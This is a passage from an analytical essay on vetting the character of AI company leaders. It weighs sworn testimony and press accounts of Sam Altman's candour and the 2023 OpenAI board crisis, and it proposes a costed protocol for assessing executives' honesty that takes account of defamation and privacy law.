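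A person can also keep a license after the evidence that supported it no longer holds. Steve Wynn, the founder of Wynn Resorts, had been licensed in Nevada for decades when *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2018 that employees accused him of sexual misconduct, which he denied. The Commission fined the company $20 million in 2019, after its investigators found that some executives had known of allegations and failed to investigate them. In 2023 Wynn agreed to pay $10 million and leave the state's casino industry, without admitting wrongdoing. Nevada had studied his finances intensively, but that did little to reveal how he treated his staff, and the people who knew worked for him.

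### Why nobody knows how well vetting works

These systems make little use of trait scores. The nuclear programs include psychological assessments, but most of their evidence concerns drinking, discipline and performance. Specific conduct is easier to check than a trait, and decisions based on it are easier to defend on appeal. Applicants can also answer a claim about something they did more easily than they can rebut a low score for Honesty-Humility.

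In every system, the assessment is possible because the authority can withhold the post. Applicants for a casino license hand over ten years of bank records because they can't run a casino without the license, and they would be unlikely to do the same just to help with a study of honesty. The same power lets an authority demand new information later and treat a refusal to answer as grounds for rejection.

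The results of vetting are hard to study because much of its effect may occur before anyone applies. Suppose 100 dishonest people would like to run a bank. Fear of exposure stops 60 of them from applying, 20 withdraw when the regulator asks difficult questions, the regulator refuses 5, and 15 get through. Vetting kept out 85 people, but the record shows only 5 refusals. It would also show 5 refusals if all 100 had applied and the regulator had approved the other 95.

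Deterrence after appointment causes a similar problem. An executive may behave better because she knows her next employer will get a frank reference, and her good behavior would then look like evidence that the regulator had judged her character correctly. Vetting might also deter honest people who dislike intrusive questions, and they too would be missing from the figures.

Researchers could still learn something from borderline cases. Some adjudicators are presumably stricter than others, so if an office assigns cases roughly at random, similar applicants will get different decisions. Researchers could check whether the borderline applicants whom lenient adjudicators approved later got into more trouble than other people with clearances. Spying is too rare to use as the measure of trouble, but fraud, security violations and dismissals are more common. Security agencies already hold most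 of the necessary data, though according to GAO they would have to clean it up first.

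## What the public record on AI company leaders shows

No regulator vets the leaders of AI companies the way bank and casino regulators vet the people they license. The nearest substitute is the public record on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Since 2023, directors, executives and former colleagues have described his honesty in memos, interviews and sworn testimony. Their accounts amount to an unplanned informant study in which nobody chose the informants systematically, many of them talked to one another first, and several now compete with him.

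### Altman's dismissal and return

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving. Its board had concluded that he was "not consistently candid" with the directors, which made their job harder. The board gave no example of anything misleading he had said. The remaining directors were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. They also replaced Greg Brockman as chairman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

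More than 750 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. They wanted Altman back, and even Sutskever signed. Altman returned five days after his dismissal. Toner and McCauley left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined. OpenAI promised that a board committee would oversee a review of what had happened.

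The committee hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people, reviewed more than 30,000 documents and finished in March 2024. According to OpenAI's published summary, WilmerHale found that the old board had dismissed Altman because it no longer trusted him, not because of worries about product safety, finances or statements to investors. It also found that the directors had described their reasons accurately and acted within their powers, but that they had rushed, without a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal." The new board expressed full confidence in him and gave him back his board seat.

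Both sides can find support in this summary. If the directors described their reasons accurately, they believed that Altman had misled them, but they could have been wrong. Conduct that doesn't require a board to dismiss someone might still be dishonest. The full report might settle the matter, but OpenAI released only the summary, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted.

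Forensic experts also tend to favor whoever hires them, and the committee that hired WilmerHale belonged to a board that had just taken Altman back. A harsh finding would have put pressure on the committee to dismiss him, when hundreds of employees had threatened to follow him out of the company. Sutskever later testified, however, that he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence.

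### The OpenAI Files and the memos

In June 2025 two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published The OpenAI Files, a long collection of complaints. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, wrote that the groups drew on lawsuits, press reports, social media posts and open letters, and that much of the material was already public. The critics included Murati and Sutskever, who had reportedly told colleagues in 2023 that they didn't want Altman in charge of developing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. They also included Dario and Daniela Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and now run Anthropic. According to a book by the journalist Karen Hao, the Amodeis described Altman's tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse".

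A collection like this helps readers find accusations, but counting them would be misleading because an article, a book and a lawsuit can all describe the same conversation. It also mixes complaints about honesty with complaints about policy. When the researcher Jan Leike left for Anthropic, he said OpenAI's safety culture had taken second place to "shiny products". That is a serious criticism, but it isn't evidence of dishonesty, because a company can neglect safety openly.

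In April 2026 *The New Yorker* reported that OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, had compiled memos about Altman. The magazine described the memos as an accumulation of "alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Some directors had taken the memos as proof that Altman could not be trusted. Several of the people involved began to testify three weeks after the magazine's report.

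### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million. In 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft, claiming they had betrayed OpenAI's charitable mission by building a business. He asked for $150 billion in damages and for Altman and Brockman to be removed from their jobs. He also owned a competitor, xAI. The trial opened in Oakland, California, at the end of April 2026, and each side's lawyers spent much of it attacking the other side's character.

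Murati testified by video that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite, and that he was sometimes deceptive with her (Bensinger and Babu, 2026). She agreed that he had set executives against one another. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that she answered "Not always" when a lawyer asked whether she had found him candid by the fall of 2023.

Murati also testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers thought a new model didn't have to go through the company's deployment safety board. When a lawyer asked whether what he had told her was true, she said "No" (Peters, *OpenAI's former CTO Mira Murati testifies Sam Altman lied about AI safety*).

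But Murati also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay on as chief executive because she feared OpenAI would fall apart without him. Documents from the trial suggest that she privately supported his dismissal at first, while also talking with him about how he might return.

Toner said that no single event led to Altman's dismissal. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported that she described a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley spoke of lies and repeated crises, and said the directors had "real doubts" about what Altman told them. She also heard that others at the company were copying his dishonesty, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Sutskever confirmed that he wrote a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He said he later signed the staff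 letter to save the company from destruction.

Altman denied it, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." When Musk's lawyer asked whether he had misled people he did business with, Altman said he did not think so, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. He said he had never meant to deceive the board and felt bad about the "misunderstandings". An honest executive and a dishonest one would probably both give these answers, so they are weak evidence either way.

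Zico Kolter, the director who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, testified that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety. He joined the board in August 2024, so he could say little from experience about what Altman told the directors in 2023.

Witnesses also criticized Musk. Altman testified that in 2017 Musk demanded complete control of a planned for-profit company and at one point suggested taking 90% of the shares. According to Altman's account in Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Musk said he wanted control only at the beginning but wouldn't sign a contract to that effect. When the other founders asked what would happen to OpenAI if Musk died, he reportedly said that control might pass to his children. Sutskever had admired Musk but found his push for control "aggressive".

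Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testified that in 2018 he challenged Musk over what he saw as a reckless plan to race toward AGI, and that Musk called him a jackass. Jurors also heard that Musk had a hot temper and lacked the technical skill to oversee AI development, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026).

Most of this evidence concerns Musk's ambition and temper, and little concerns his honesty. The closest thing to a broken commitment is his initial pledge of $1 billion to OpenAI, which was far more than he gave. Musk testified that he had started to lose confidence in Altman and Brockman during the 2017 negotiations, which might explain why he gave less.

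The trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, said the case came down to whom the jurors believed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026). But on May 18 the nine jurors took about two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, and the judge accepted it, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, noted that the jurors did not rule on the merits of Musk's complaint, so OpenAI's win doesn't show whether Altman, Musk or anyone else was honest. Musk promised to appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

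### Who saw what

Several of the people who accused Altman relied on the same source, so their accusations are less independent than they look. The best evidence is *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, which records Sutskever's sworn testimony from October 2025. He said that "most or all" of the screenshots in his 52-page memo to the directors had come from Murati.

The memo also claimed that Y Combinator, the startup incubator Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behavior. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who heard it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever didn't check it with Lightcap, and it was fourth-hand at best by the time the directors read it. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, said publicly in 2024 that it had not fired Altman but had asked him to choose between running Y Combinator and running OpenAI.

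Sutskever also didn't speak to Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion about the safety review Altman had supposedly misreported, or to Diane Yoon, who had been present at meetings between Murati and Altman. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He had fully believed Murati. Asked about the safety review, he said he had thought he knew what happened, but his knowledge was second-hand. Nothing he had learned since then had changed his view, but he now regarded second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation."

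The memo was also one-sided because of how it came about. Sutskever had already told the independent directors what he thought of Altman when they asked him for screenshots to support his view. He didn't show the memo to Altman because he feared Altman would "find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". This may have been sensible, but it meant that nobody had pointed out any mistakes the memo contained before the directors acted.

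Some of the evidence was first-hand. Sutskever said that Altman had told him and another researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run. The directors knew directly what Altman had told them in meetings, but they relied on other people to learn whether it was true.

| Witness | What they knew directly | What they had from others | Possible reasons for bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murati | What Altman told her, including about the safety review | Why he left Y Combinator | Briefly held his job; later founded another AI company |
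| Sutskever | Conflicting statements about how the company would be run | Most of his memo | Founded another AI company; still has a stake in OpenAI |
| Toner | What Altman told the board | Sutskever's memo and executives' complaints | Altman had discussed her removal with Sutskever; she lost her seat |
| McCauley | What Altman told the board | The same memo and complaints | Lost her seat |
| Dario Amodei | Altman's conduct up to 2020 | Unclear | Runs a leading competitor |

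The table has five witnesses but perhaps only three largely separate sources: Murati, Amodei and the directors' own dealings with Altman. In a hypothetical group where one in twenty executives is untrustworthy, and untrustworthy executives are three times as likely to be accused, five independent accusations would raise the probability that an executive is untrustworthy from 5% to about 93%. Three would raise it to 59%, and one accusation repeated by four other people to only 14%. Nobody knows the right multiplier for a real accusation, but a board that counts accusers without tracing where each got their information could be badly overconfident.

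Readers who rely on the press are one more step away from the events, and even good reporters disagree about what witnesses said. Bensinger and Babu reported that Murati said Altman was "creating chaos", while Bloomberg reported that she said it about Musk. The first version is more likely, since Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, at about the time Murati joined its leadership.

### Rivals, supporters and people nobody asked

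Murati, Sutskever and Amodei all run companies that could benefit if people distrust Altman. But Sutskever testified that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, that this interest had grown since he left, and that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Damaging OpenAI's chief executive could therefore cost Sutskever money, which makes his testimony somewhat more believable.

Semafor's description suggests that Amodei compiled his memos while he still worked at OpenAI, before he had a competing company to promote. If so, they are better evidence than anything he has said about Altman since. They still aren't neutral, because he was already in a struggle over who would run OpenAI's research.

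Toner and McCauley held no shares in OpenAI, so money is unlikely to have motivated them. OpenAI's lawyer suggested another motive for Toner. In October 2023 she published an article that, as Sutskever recalled, criticized OpenAI and praised Anthropic. He thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported removing her. Within days of Altman's dismissal, the directors discussed merging with Anthropic, and both Amodeis joined a call about it. Sutskever opposed a merger and recalled that the other directors were much more open to it. The talks soon ended.

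The OpenAI board's merger talks with Anthropic don't show whether Altman had misled the directors. The directors had just lost their chief executive and needed someone to run the company, which is a more ordinary explanation for the talks than that some of them wanted Anthropic to win.

Altman's supporters had interests too. Achiam, who testified for OpenAI, said his stake in the company was worth more than $50 million. Hundreds of the employees who signed the letter presumably had less at stake, but many would have lost money if OpenAI had collapsed. They may also have signed because colleagues pressed them to or because they liked Altman.

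The letter is therefore very weak evidence that employees thought Altman honest. Sutskever signed it only weeks after accusing him of a pattern of lying, and Murati wanted him to stay although, by her account, he had deceived her. If two of his most important critics could want him back, many other people who distrusted him could too. An anonymous survey that asked separately whether Altman told the truth and whether he should return would have been much stronger evidence.

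Some of the most useful witnesses have said little in public. D'Angelo was on the board that dismissed Altman and on the one that expressed full confidence in him less than four months later. He may have changed his mind about Altman's honesty, or he may have decided that OpenAI couldn't manage without him. His reasons would be especially informative because he knew both the original complaints and the results of the review.

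Sutskever's memo also named people the directors could talk to, such as the research executive Bob McGrew. Sutskever didn't know whether anyone had talked to them. One section accused Altman of "subtle retaliation" against Murati for giving him critical feedback. Such retaliation would have given other critics a reason to keep quiet, and Yoon could have said so if the accusation was false.

### Accusations that somebody could check

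Nobody can directly check overall judgments such as "a consistent pattern of lying" or "honest and trustworthy". But some of the accusations concern particular statements or decisions, and an investigator with access to OpenAI's records could probably settle several of them quickly.

| Accusation or concern | Who raised it | What could help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Altman misreported the lawyers' view of a safety review | Murati | Messages from the time and Kwon's account |
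| Altman gave two people conflicting plans for running the company | Sutskever | What each of them wrote down or received |
| Y Combinator pushed Altman out | Sutskever, relying on Murati and Lightcap | People who ran Y Combinator then |
| OpenAI did business with companies Altman partly owned | Musk's lawyers | Board minutes showing what he disclosed and whether he took part |

The first of these matters most, because it concerns whether Altman told the truth about a safety review. Musk's lawyer told the court that Altman had released a model without the review and had falsely said that it didn't need one. According to Sutskever's memo, the model was GPT-4 Turbo. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, said no board should accept such conduct, but he was assuming that the lawyer's account was true. Sutskever didn't know whether the model had gone through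 the review or whether Altman had wanted it to.

The dispute could have an innocent explanation, such as Murati misunderstanding Altman, Altman misunderstanding Kwon, or Kwon changing his mind. It resembles the dispute over Jes Staley's letter to the UK regulator, where investigators could compare a specific statement with old emails. A similar check here would require a few messages and one interview, and WilmerHale may have done it.

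This accusation can be reconciled with WilmerHale's finding that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety if the directors were worried about whether Altman told the truth about the procedure, rather than whether the model was dangerous.

Conflicting plans are harder to interpret, because a leader who tells two people what each wants to hear may be lying to at least one of them, or may be undecided and keen to avoid an argument. OpenAI's lawyer made a similar point by asking Sutskever whether he had really perceived this as lying. The effect on people who work with such a leader may be much the same whether he is lying or undecided. Knowing whether he corrected the misunderstanding once he noticed it would help someone judge his honesty.

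Questions about financial interests are the easiest to answer from documents. Musk's lawyers pointed to OpenAI's dealings with the payments company Stripe, the chipmaker Cerebras and the fusion company Helion. Altman has a stake in all three and until recently chaired Helion's board, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Owning part of a supplier isn't dishonest unless the owner hides it from the directors who approve the contract. Board minutes should show whether Altman told them.

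If an investigator confirmed several of these accusations, from different years and different witnesses, that would be much stronger evidence of a pattern than any number of people repeating that there was one. The current public evidence justifies a careful investigation of Altman's candor, but it doesn't establish a pattern of lying or clear him.

### Huang and the Amodeis

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also lost his job over his conduct and got it back within days. In November 2026 he admitted to an affair with a woman suspected of being a Chinese spy. The board at first backed him before its own inquiry had finished, according to Lin (2026), in *‘Stay, with less’*, who reported experts' worries that directors in office since 1993 might be too close to judge him.

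Huang then resigned, and the board unanimously accepted his resignation. Its chairman said it did not intend to bring him back. Six days later, the board voted unanimously to reinstate him, Huamani and Chan (2026) reported in *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO*. The directors cited discussions with Huang and "input" from senior US officials, and President Trump said his own intervention had been crucial.

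An affair alone is weak evidence of whether an executive tells his board the truth. It matters more whether Huang put confidential information at risk and whether Nvidia misled anyone about it. California's Department of Justice is asking whether advanced chips or company secrets went to China and whether Nvidia misled investors and the public, but it has not announced any findings.

Huang's supporters also wrote a letter. *‘Heroes have flaws’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an interviewer told Altman it looked like a copy of the one his own supporters wrote in 2023. Altman replied that he didn't know enough to say whether Huang should return. Both boards reversed their decisions under heavy pressure, one from employees and the other from the government, so a board's decision to take a leader back is poor evidence that it has stopped doubting him.

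The public evidence about Anthropic's leaders is much thinner, and little of it concerns honesty. According to Sutskever's memo, Dario Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought these conditions were unfair but admitted that he didn't know the exact terms. He blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting them. Even if Sutskever was right, the episode suggests that Amodei was ambitious, not that he deceived anyone. Sutskever also recalled that Anthropic's leaders were excited about the idea of a merger when they discussed it on a call, which likewise suggests ambition rather than deception.

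In Amodei's favor, Achiam testified that after he argued with Musk, Amodei gave him a golden trophy shaped like a jackass, with an inscription urging him to keep it up "for safety". This was a kind gesture to a colleague who had spoken up, but it is a single anecdote from 2018.

Fewer people have accused the Amodeis of dishonesty than have accused Altman, but this does not show that the Amodeis are more honest. Musk's lawsuit forced Altman's former colleagues to testify under oath and brought private messages into court. Anthropic's leaders have not faced a comparable trial, and much of what the public knows about them in this period comes from witnesses whom lawyers were questioning about someone else.

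## What a workable assessment would contain and cost

A structured assessment would ask the colleagues of every AI leader the same questions, whether or not a lawsuit had forced those colleagues to testify. An outside group could conduct it without the leader's consent, a board or investor could commission it in confidence, or the law could make it a condition of holding the post.

### Three designs

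*The New Yorker*'s investigation of Altman is the fullest example of an assessment from outside. Its writers, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that they had worked on it for more than a year and spoken to over 100 people close to him. They also spoke to Altman more than a dozen times, counting the final fact check. The leader can't veto this kind of assessment, which is its great advantage. But reporters see only the documents somebody gives them, and they hear mostly from people willing to talk.

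A group that compiles a public dossier may also be campaigning for a particular outcome. Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), which announced one such dossier, cited hundreds of sources and used them to argue against OpenAI's restructuring. A group with that aim has little reason to look for former employees who found Altman straightforward.

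A board has much better access. It can open the company's email, tell current employees to cooperate and release former ones from promises of silence. But it chooses the assessor, pays the bill and decides who sees the result, as OpenAI's board did with WilmerHale. It would help if the board promised beforehand to publish a summary in a fixed form whatever the outcome, and if somebody outside the leader's circle picked the assessor. At Anthropic, the trust could pick the assessor. At OpenAI, the obvious candidates to do so are Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, the only two members of the Foundation's board who aren't voting members of the company's board.

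A fitness test required by law is the only design that would let assessors get the company's documents over the objections of a founder who controls the votes. It would also give leaders a right of appeal. But lawmakers would have to agree on who needs to pass it, and Nevada's trouble with Frank Rosenthal suggests that they should decide this by a person's power rather than job title.

| | Public dossier | Board or investor | Legal fitness test |
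|---|---|---|---|
| Can the leader refuse? | No | Usually | Only by giving up the post |
| Access to company documents | Public or leaked ones | Yes, if the board insists | Yes |
| Likely source of bias | Funders, rivals, angry ex-colleagues | The client | Politicians and the industry |
| Who sees the result | Everyone | The client, unless agreed otherwise | The regulator, and the public in part |
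| Earliest start | Now | Now | After new legislation |

A board-commissioned assessment with a published summary looks like the best place to start. Documents could settle several accusations against Altman that years of testimony have not settled. A public dossier is a reasonable fallback when a board won't cooperate.

### Existing proposals

Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for assessing the leaders of AI companies. Michael Watkins suggested psychological fitness tests for them, but offered his sample test only as an illustration.

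In March 2026 William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse published *Concrete Projects in AGI Preparedness* with Forethought, a research group. The newsletter version, *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, recommends eight projects. One is an independent organization that would evaluate the character of AI models, not of the people who control them. It would compare a company's published rules for its model with what the model does under stress.

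One of the tools on the list, "reliability tracking", could help assess human leaders, though none of the eight is a plan to do so. It would collect a public figure's past claims, predictions and promises, compare them with what happened and calculate a rating. It would cost little and would not need anyone's consent. But it would miss what leaders say in private, and most of the accusations against Altman concern private conversations.

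A legal test could come out of plans for an industry regulator modeled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Google and its AI chief, Demis Hassabis, backed the idea in mid-2026. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Trump administration was considering such a body, also under the SEC.

In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) proposed a body that companies building the most capable models would have to join. Its rules would have the force of law once a government agency approved them. Safety officers who sign off on a model's evaluations might need a license, but Thomas proposed no fitness test for chief executives, who can overrule those officers.

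Such a test has precedents in finance. Stockbrokers have to register with FINRA, people with certain convictions or regulatory bans generally can't work in the industry without special permission, and a firm has to report why a broker left.

A private regulator like FINRA would face two difficulties. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. The courts have not gone that far, but in 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private body would probably need the same kind of review before it removed a chief executive. The second difficulty is rivalry between companies. Thomas expects them to support enforcement partly because they want their rivals scrutinized, which may work well for testing models but would be dangerous if the companies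 were judging one another's leaders.

### A protocol for one leader

Suppose the board of an AI company agrees to an assessment of its chief executive. The assessors could proceed like this:

1. Secure the evidence. Before the executive learns what the assessors will ask about, someone copies the relevant email, messages and board papers.
2. List every close colleague from the past 10 to 15 years, including direct reports, fellow executives, directors, co-founders, assistants and major business partners. The names come from payroll records, organization charts and minutes, and not from the executive. The list might have 120 people on it.
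3. Sort the names into six groups, by three periods of her career and by which side each person took in the main dispute of that period.
4. Draw four names at random from each group and invite them. If someone refuses, draw another name from the same group and record the refusal.
5. Ask each informant to rate the executive in writing before the interview, so that the interviewer's questions can't influence the rating. The form also asks about money the informant could gain or lose and whom they have talked to about her.
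6. Interview all 24 people separately about specific acts.
7. Check the important acts against documents, and check a random sample of the executive's statements to her board.
8. Have two assessors read everything and score it in writing before they discuss it.
9. Send the executive each accusation in enough detail to answer, give her a month, and check her answers as carefully as the accusations.
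10. Publish a summary with her reply, the number of refusals in each group and the margin of error.

Sorting people by faction is hard. The letter that OpenAI employees signed in 2023 would not separate the factions, because nearly everyone signed it, including Sutskever. Resignations and written arguments from the time would be better guides. An assessor could divide people who took no side between the two groups at random.

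The interviews need questions that allow for good answers as well as bad ones:

- What did she promise you, or promise others in front of you, and what happened?
- When did she have information that you, the board or the public needed, and what did she do with it?
- Who openly disagreed with her, and how did she treat them over the following year?

For each act, the interviewer asks when it happened, who else was there, whether the informant saw it or heard about it, and what record might exist.

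An episode Farrow described to WNYC Studios would suit this method. By one account, Altman accused Dario and Daniela Amodei of working against him and said he had heard it from another executive. The Amodeis called in the executive, who denied saying it, and Altman replied that he had never said it either. An assessor could ask all four people separately what happened. Asking them the next day would have been better, because people who have retold a story for years tend to remember the retelling rather than the event.

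The random check of statements matters because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or courage. An assessor might pick 30 factual statements from several years of board papers and compare each with what the company knew at the time. If all 30 are accurate, the true share of misleading statements could still be as high as about 10%. This check would therefore expose a habit of misleading the board but could easily miss one serious lie.

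### The margin of error

The panel's average rating is subject to sampling error. If informants' ratings of the same executive on a five-point scale typically differ from the average by one point, the average of 24 ratings has a margin of error of about 0.4 points either way. That is wide because people usually rate colleagues and friends around 4 out of 5 for honesty, so many executives would fall within 0.4 points of one another.

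Refusals can create a much larger error. If 40 people receive invitations, 24 take part and 6 of those 24 saw the executive mislead someone about something important, 25% of participants are witnesses. The true figure for all 40 is 15% if none of the 16 who refused saw anything similar, and 55% if all of them did. The summary should give this whole range. An assessor could narrow it by asking people who refuse an interview to answer one yes-or-no question anonymously.

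The margin of error is even wider for predictions. If the score correlates with later conduct at 0.3, it narrows the range of conduct one could reasonably expect from a particular executive by only about 5% (the square root of 1 − 0.3² is 0.95). The summary should therefore start with the acts that the assessors confirmed, followed by those they disproved and those they couldn't settle, and give the average rating near the end.

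### What it would cost

The hours in this table are assumptions. If ten leaders were assessed, some colleagues would know more than one of them, so 160 longer interviews could replace 240 shorter ones.

| Task | One leader | Ten leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Listing, sorting and inviting colleagues | 90 hours | 500 hours |
| Interviews, with preparation and notes | 180 hours (24 interviews) | 1,440 hours (160 interviews) |
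| Checking reported acts against documents | 200 hours | 1,800 hours |
| Checking 30 random statements per leader | 120 hours | 1,200 hours |
| Scoring by two assessors | 80 hours | 800 hours |
| Handling the leader's reply | 80 hours | 800 hours |
| Writing the summary and full findings | 100 hours | 800 hours |
| **Total** | **850 hours** | **7,340 hours** |

The prices are also assumptions:

| Item | One leader | Ten leaders |
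|---|---|---|
| Staff and overheads, at $300 an hour | $255,000 | $2,202,000 |
| Legal review, at $800 an hour | $100,000 | $640,000 |
| Two hours of independent legal advice per informant, at $500 an hour | $24,000 | $160,000 |
| Insurance against lawsuits | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Travel and secure storage | $25,000 | $120,000 |
| Reserve of 20% | $90,800 | $664,400 |
| **Total** | **about $545,000** | **about $4.0 million** |

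A few real investigations suggest these figures are plausible. Ben Pace's *Closing Notes on Nonlinear Investigation* (2023) describes an inquiry into how a small nonprofit had treated two former employees. It took about 320 hours over six months, although Pace had first estimated 100 to 200 hours. An inquiry into a chief executive, with company records to search, could easily take two or three times as long.

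Pace guessed that such work would be worth continuing full time for around $800,000 a year, or about $400 an hour. A private investigator's article on LexBlog prices a four-hour background check at $2,390, or nearly $600 an hour. IRE, an association of investigative reporters, cites a ten-article newspaper series from 2008 that took six months and cost $216,500, which would be well over $300,000 today.

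Paying the investigator's rate, or taking twice as many hours, would raise the cost for one leader to about $850,000. Some accusations concern technical tests, and checking those may require an AI engineer. Thomas puts such engineers' pay at roughly $1 million a year, so a week's help would cost about $20,000, which the reserve could cover.

At $545,000, the full assessment would cost about 90 times as much as a US top-secret investigation and some 50 times what private equity investors paid for a four-hour interview with a candidate, but about the same as a complicated casino license. The investigator on LexBlog argued that a $3,000 check is worthwhile before a $3 million investment because it adds only 0.1% to the cost. OpenAI raised about $122 billion in a single funding round, according to WNYC Studios, and the assessment would cost an investor in that round less than a two-hundred-thousandth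 of the total raised.

The biggest cost missing from the table is a lawsuit. Defending a defamation case through trial can cost more than the whole assessment. An insurer would probably want to approve the legal review first, might exclude some of the risk, and could refuse to cover a public dossier on a billionaire at any reasonable price.

### Getting colleagues to talk

The executive may refuse to take part. An honest person can have good reasons for that, such as privacy or doubts about the assessor, so a refusal shouldn't lower her score. A board can avoid the problem with new executives by writing the assessment into their contracts, but it has little leverage over a founder who already controls the company.

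Former employees may have signed non-disparagement agreements, which bar them from criticizing the company. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign them and told some that they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. After this became public in May 2024, the company released most former employees from the agreements. In July 2024, Anthropic said it would not enforce its own agreements against people who raised safety concerns. That commitment might not protect someone who described a lie about pay or promotion.

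US securities rules stop companies from using such agreements to keep people from reporting possible violations to the SEC, but the rules don't protect people who talk to a private assessor. An assessor who knowingly persuades someone to break a contract could also be sued. The best remedy is a short written waiver from the company that covers anything an informant tells the assessors. An outside group can also ask for a waiver and publish the company's answer.

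People's fear of speaking is harder to remove than a contract that forbids it. When Pace wanted to post a one-paragraph warning about the nonprofit, the person who had raised the concern asked him not to, because it could bring severe consequences for the two former employees. Four other people would talk only if he kept their information from the team that handled complaints in their community. Some of them thought they could lose funding if they shared it. The AI field is similarly small, and a former executive's next investor or employer may well be a friend of the person she criticized.

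Several precautions would help protect informants. Inviting 40 people makes it harder to guess who talked. Informants can correct the notes of their own interviews, and a law firm outside the company can hold the list that links names to notes. The assessors should avoid using an AI model run by the executive's company to process the interviews.

However, assessors can't promise informants complete secrecy. Courts can order people to hand over notes, just as private messages from Altman's former colleagues became evidence. If the company's lawyers run the assessment, legal privilege may protect the notes, but that privilege usually belongs to the company, which can waive it. Informants should also be told that if they describe a meeting of four people, the executive will probably work out who the source was.

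### Defamation, privacy and employment law

In the United States, public figures who sue for defamation must prove that a statement was false and that the publisher knew this or recklessly ignored the possibility. The best-known AI executives would almost certainly count as public figures, but a little-known trustee might not, and would then have less to prove. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, lets defendants ask a court for early dismissal of weak lawsuits over speech on public issues.

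American defamation law is another reason to report specific acts rather than scores. An opinion is usually safe to publish if the facts behind it are public. A low honesty score based on secret interviews is riskier, because it implies damaging facts that readers can't check.

Under the defamation laws of many European countries, the publisher has to prove that a damaging factual claim is true. A rule of thumb for anything people will read there is to publish only what documents or several direct witnesses support. An EU directive that member states had to adopt by May 2026 gives people who speak out on public matters some protection against abusive cross-border lawsuits.

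Privacy law is a bigger obstacle in the EU than in the US. An organization covered by the General Data Protection Regulation needs a legal basis for collecting personal information. It usually has to tell people within a month that it holds information about them, and they can ask for a copy. These rules would make it difficult to keep a dossier secret and harder to protect informants' anonymity. Journalists have exemptions, but these vary by country, and it is unclear whether a research group that scores executives would qualify.

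The main American obstacle to a confidential assessment is the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which also covers reports on a person's character or reputation that outside firms regularly prepare for employers. The employer needs the person's written permission and has to show her the report before using it against her. Investigations of suspected misconduct are exempt, so a board can look into a specific accusation without the executive's permission, but it generally needs her permission for a routine assessment of her character.

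Asking about conduct, such as whether an executive kept her promises, also avoids the limits that employment law places on other methods. US law bars most private employers from using lie detectors. A psychological test that can diagnose a mental disorder may count as a medical examination, which an employer can require of current staff only if the job justifies it. The EU's AI Act bans most use of AI to infer emotions at work.

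### Rivals and rehearsed leaders

Farrow's interview with WNYC Studios shows why claims from rivals need checking. Farrow said he got close to a dozen calls from officials, investors and competitors, many of them about a lurid allegation concerning Altman's private life. He also saw dossiers from Altman's opponents, some compiled by intermediaries Musk had paid. People across the industry repeated the allegation as common knowledge, but Farrow and Marantz investigated it for months and found no evidence.

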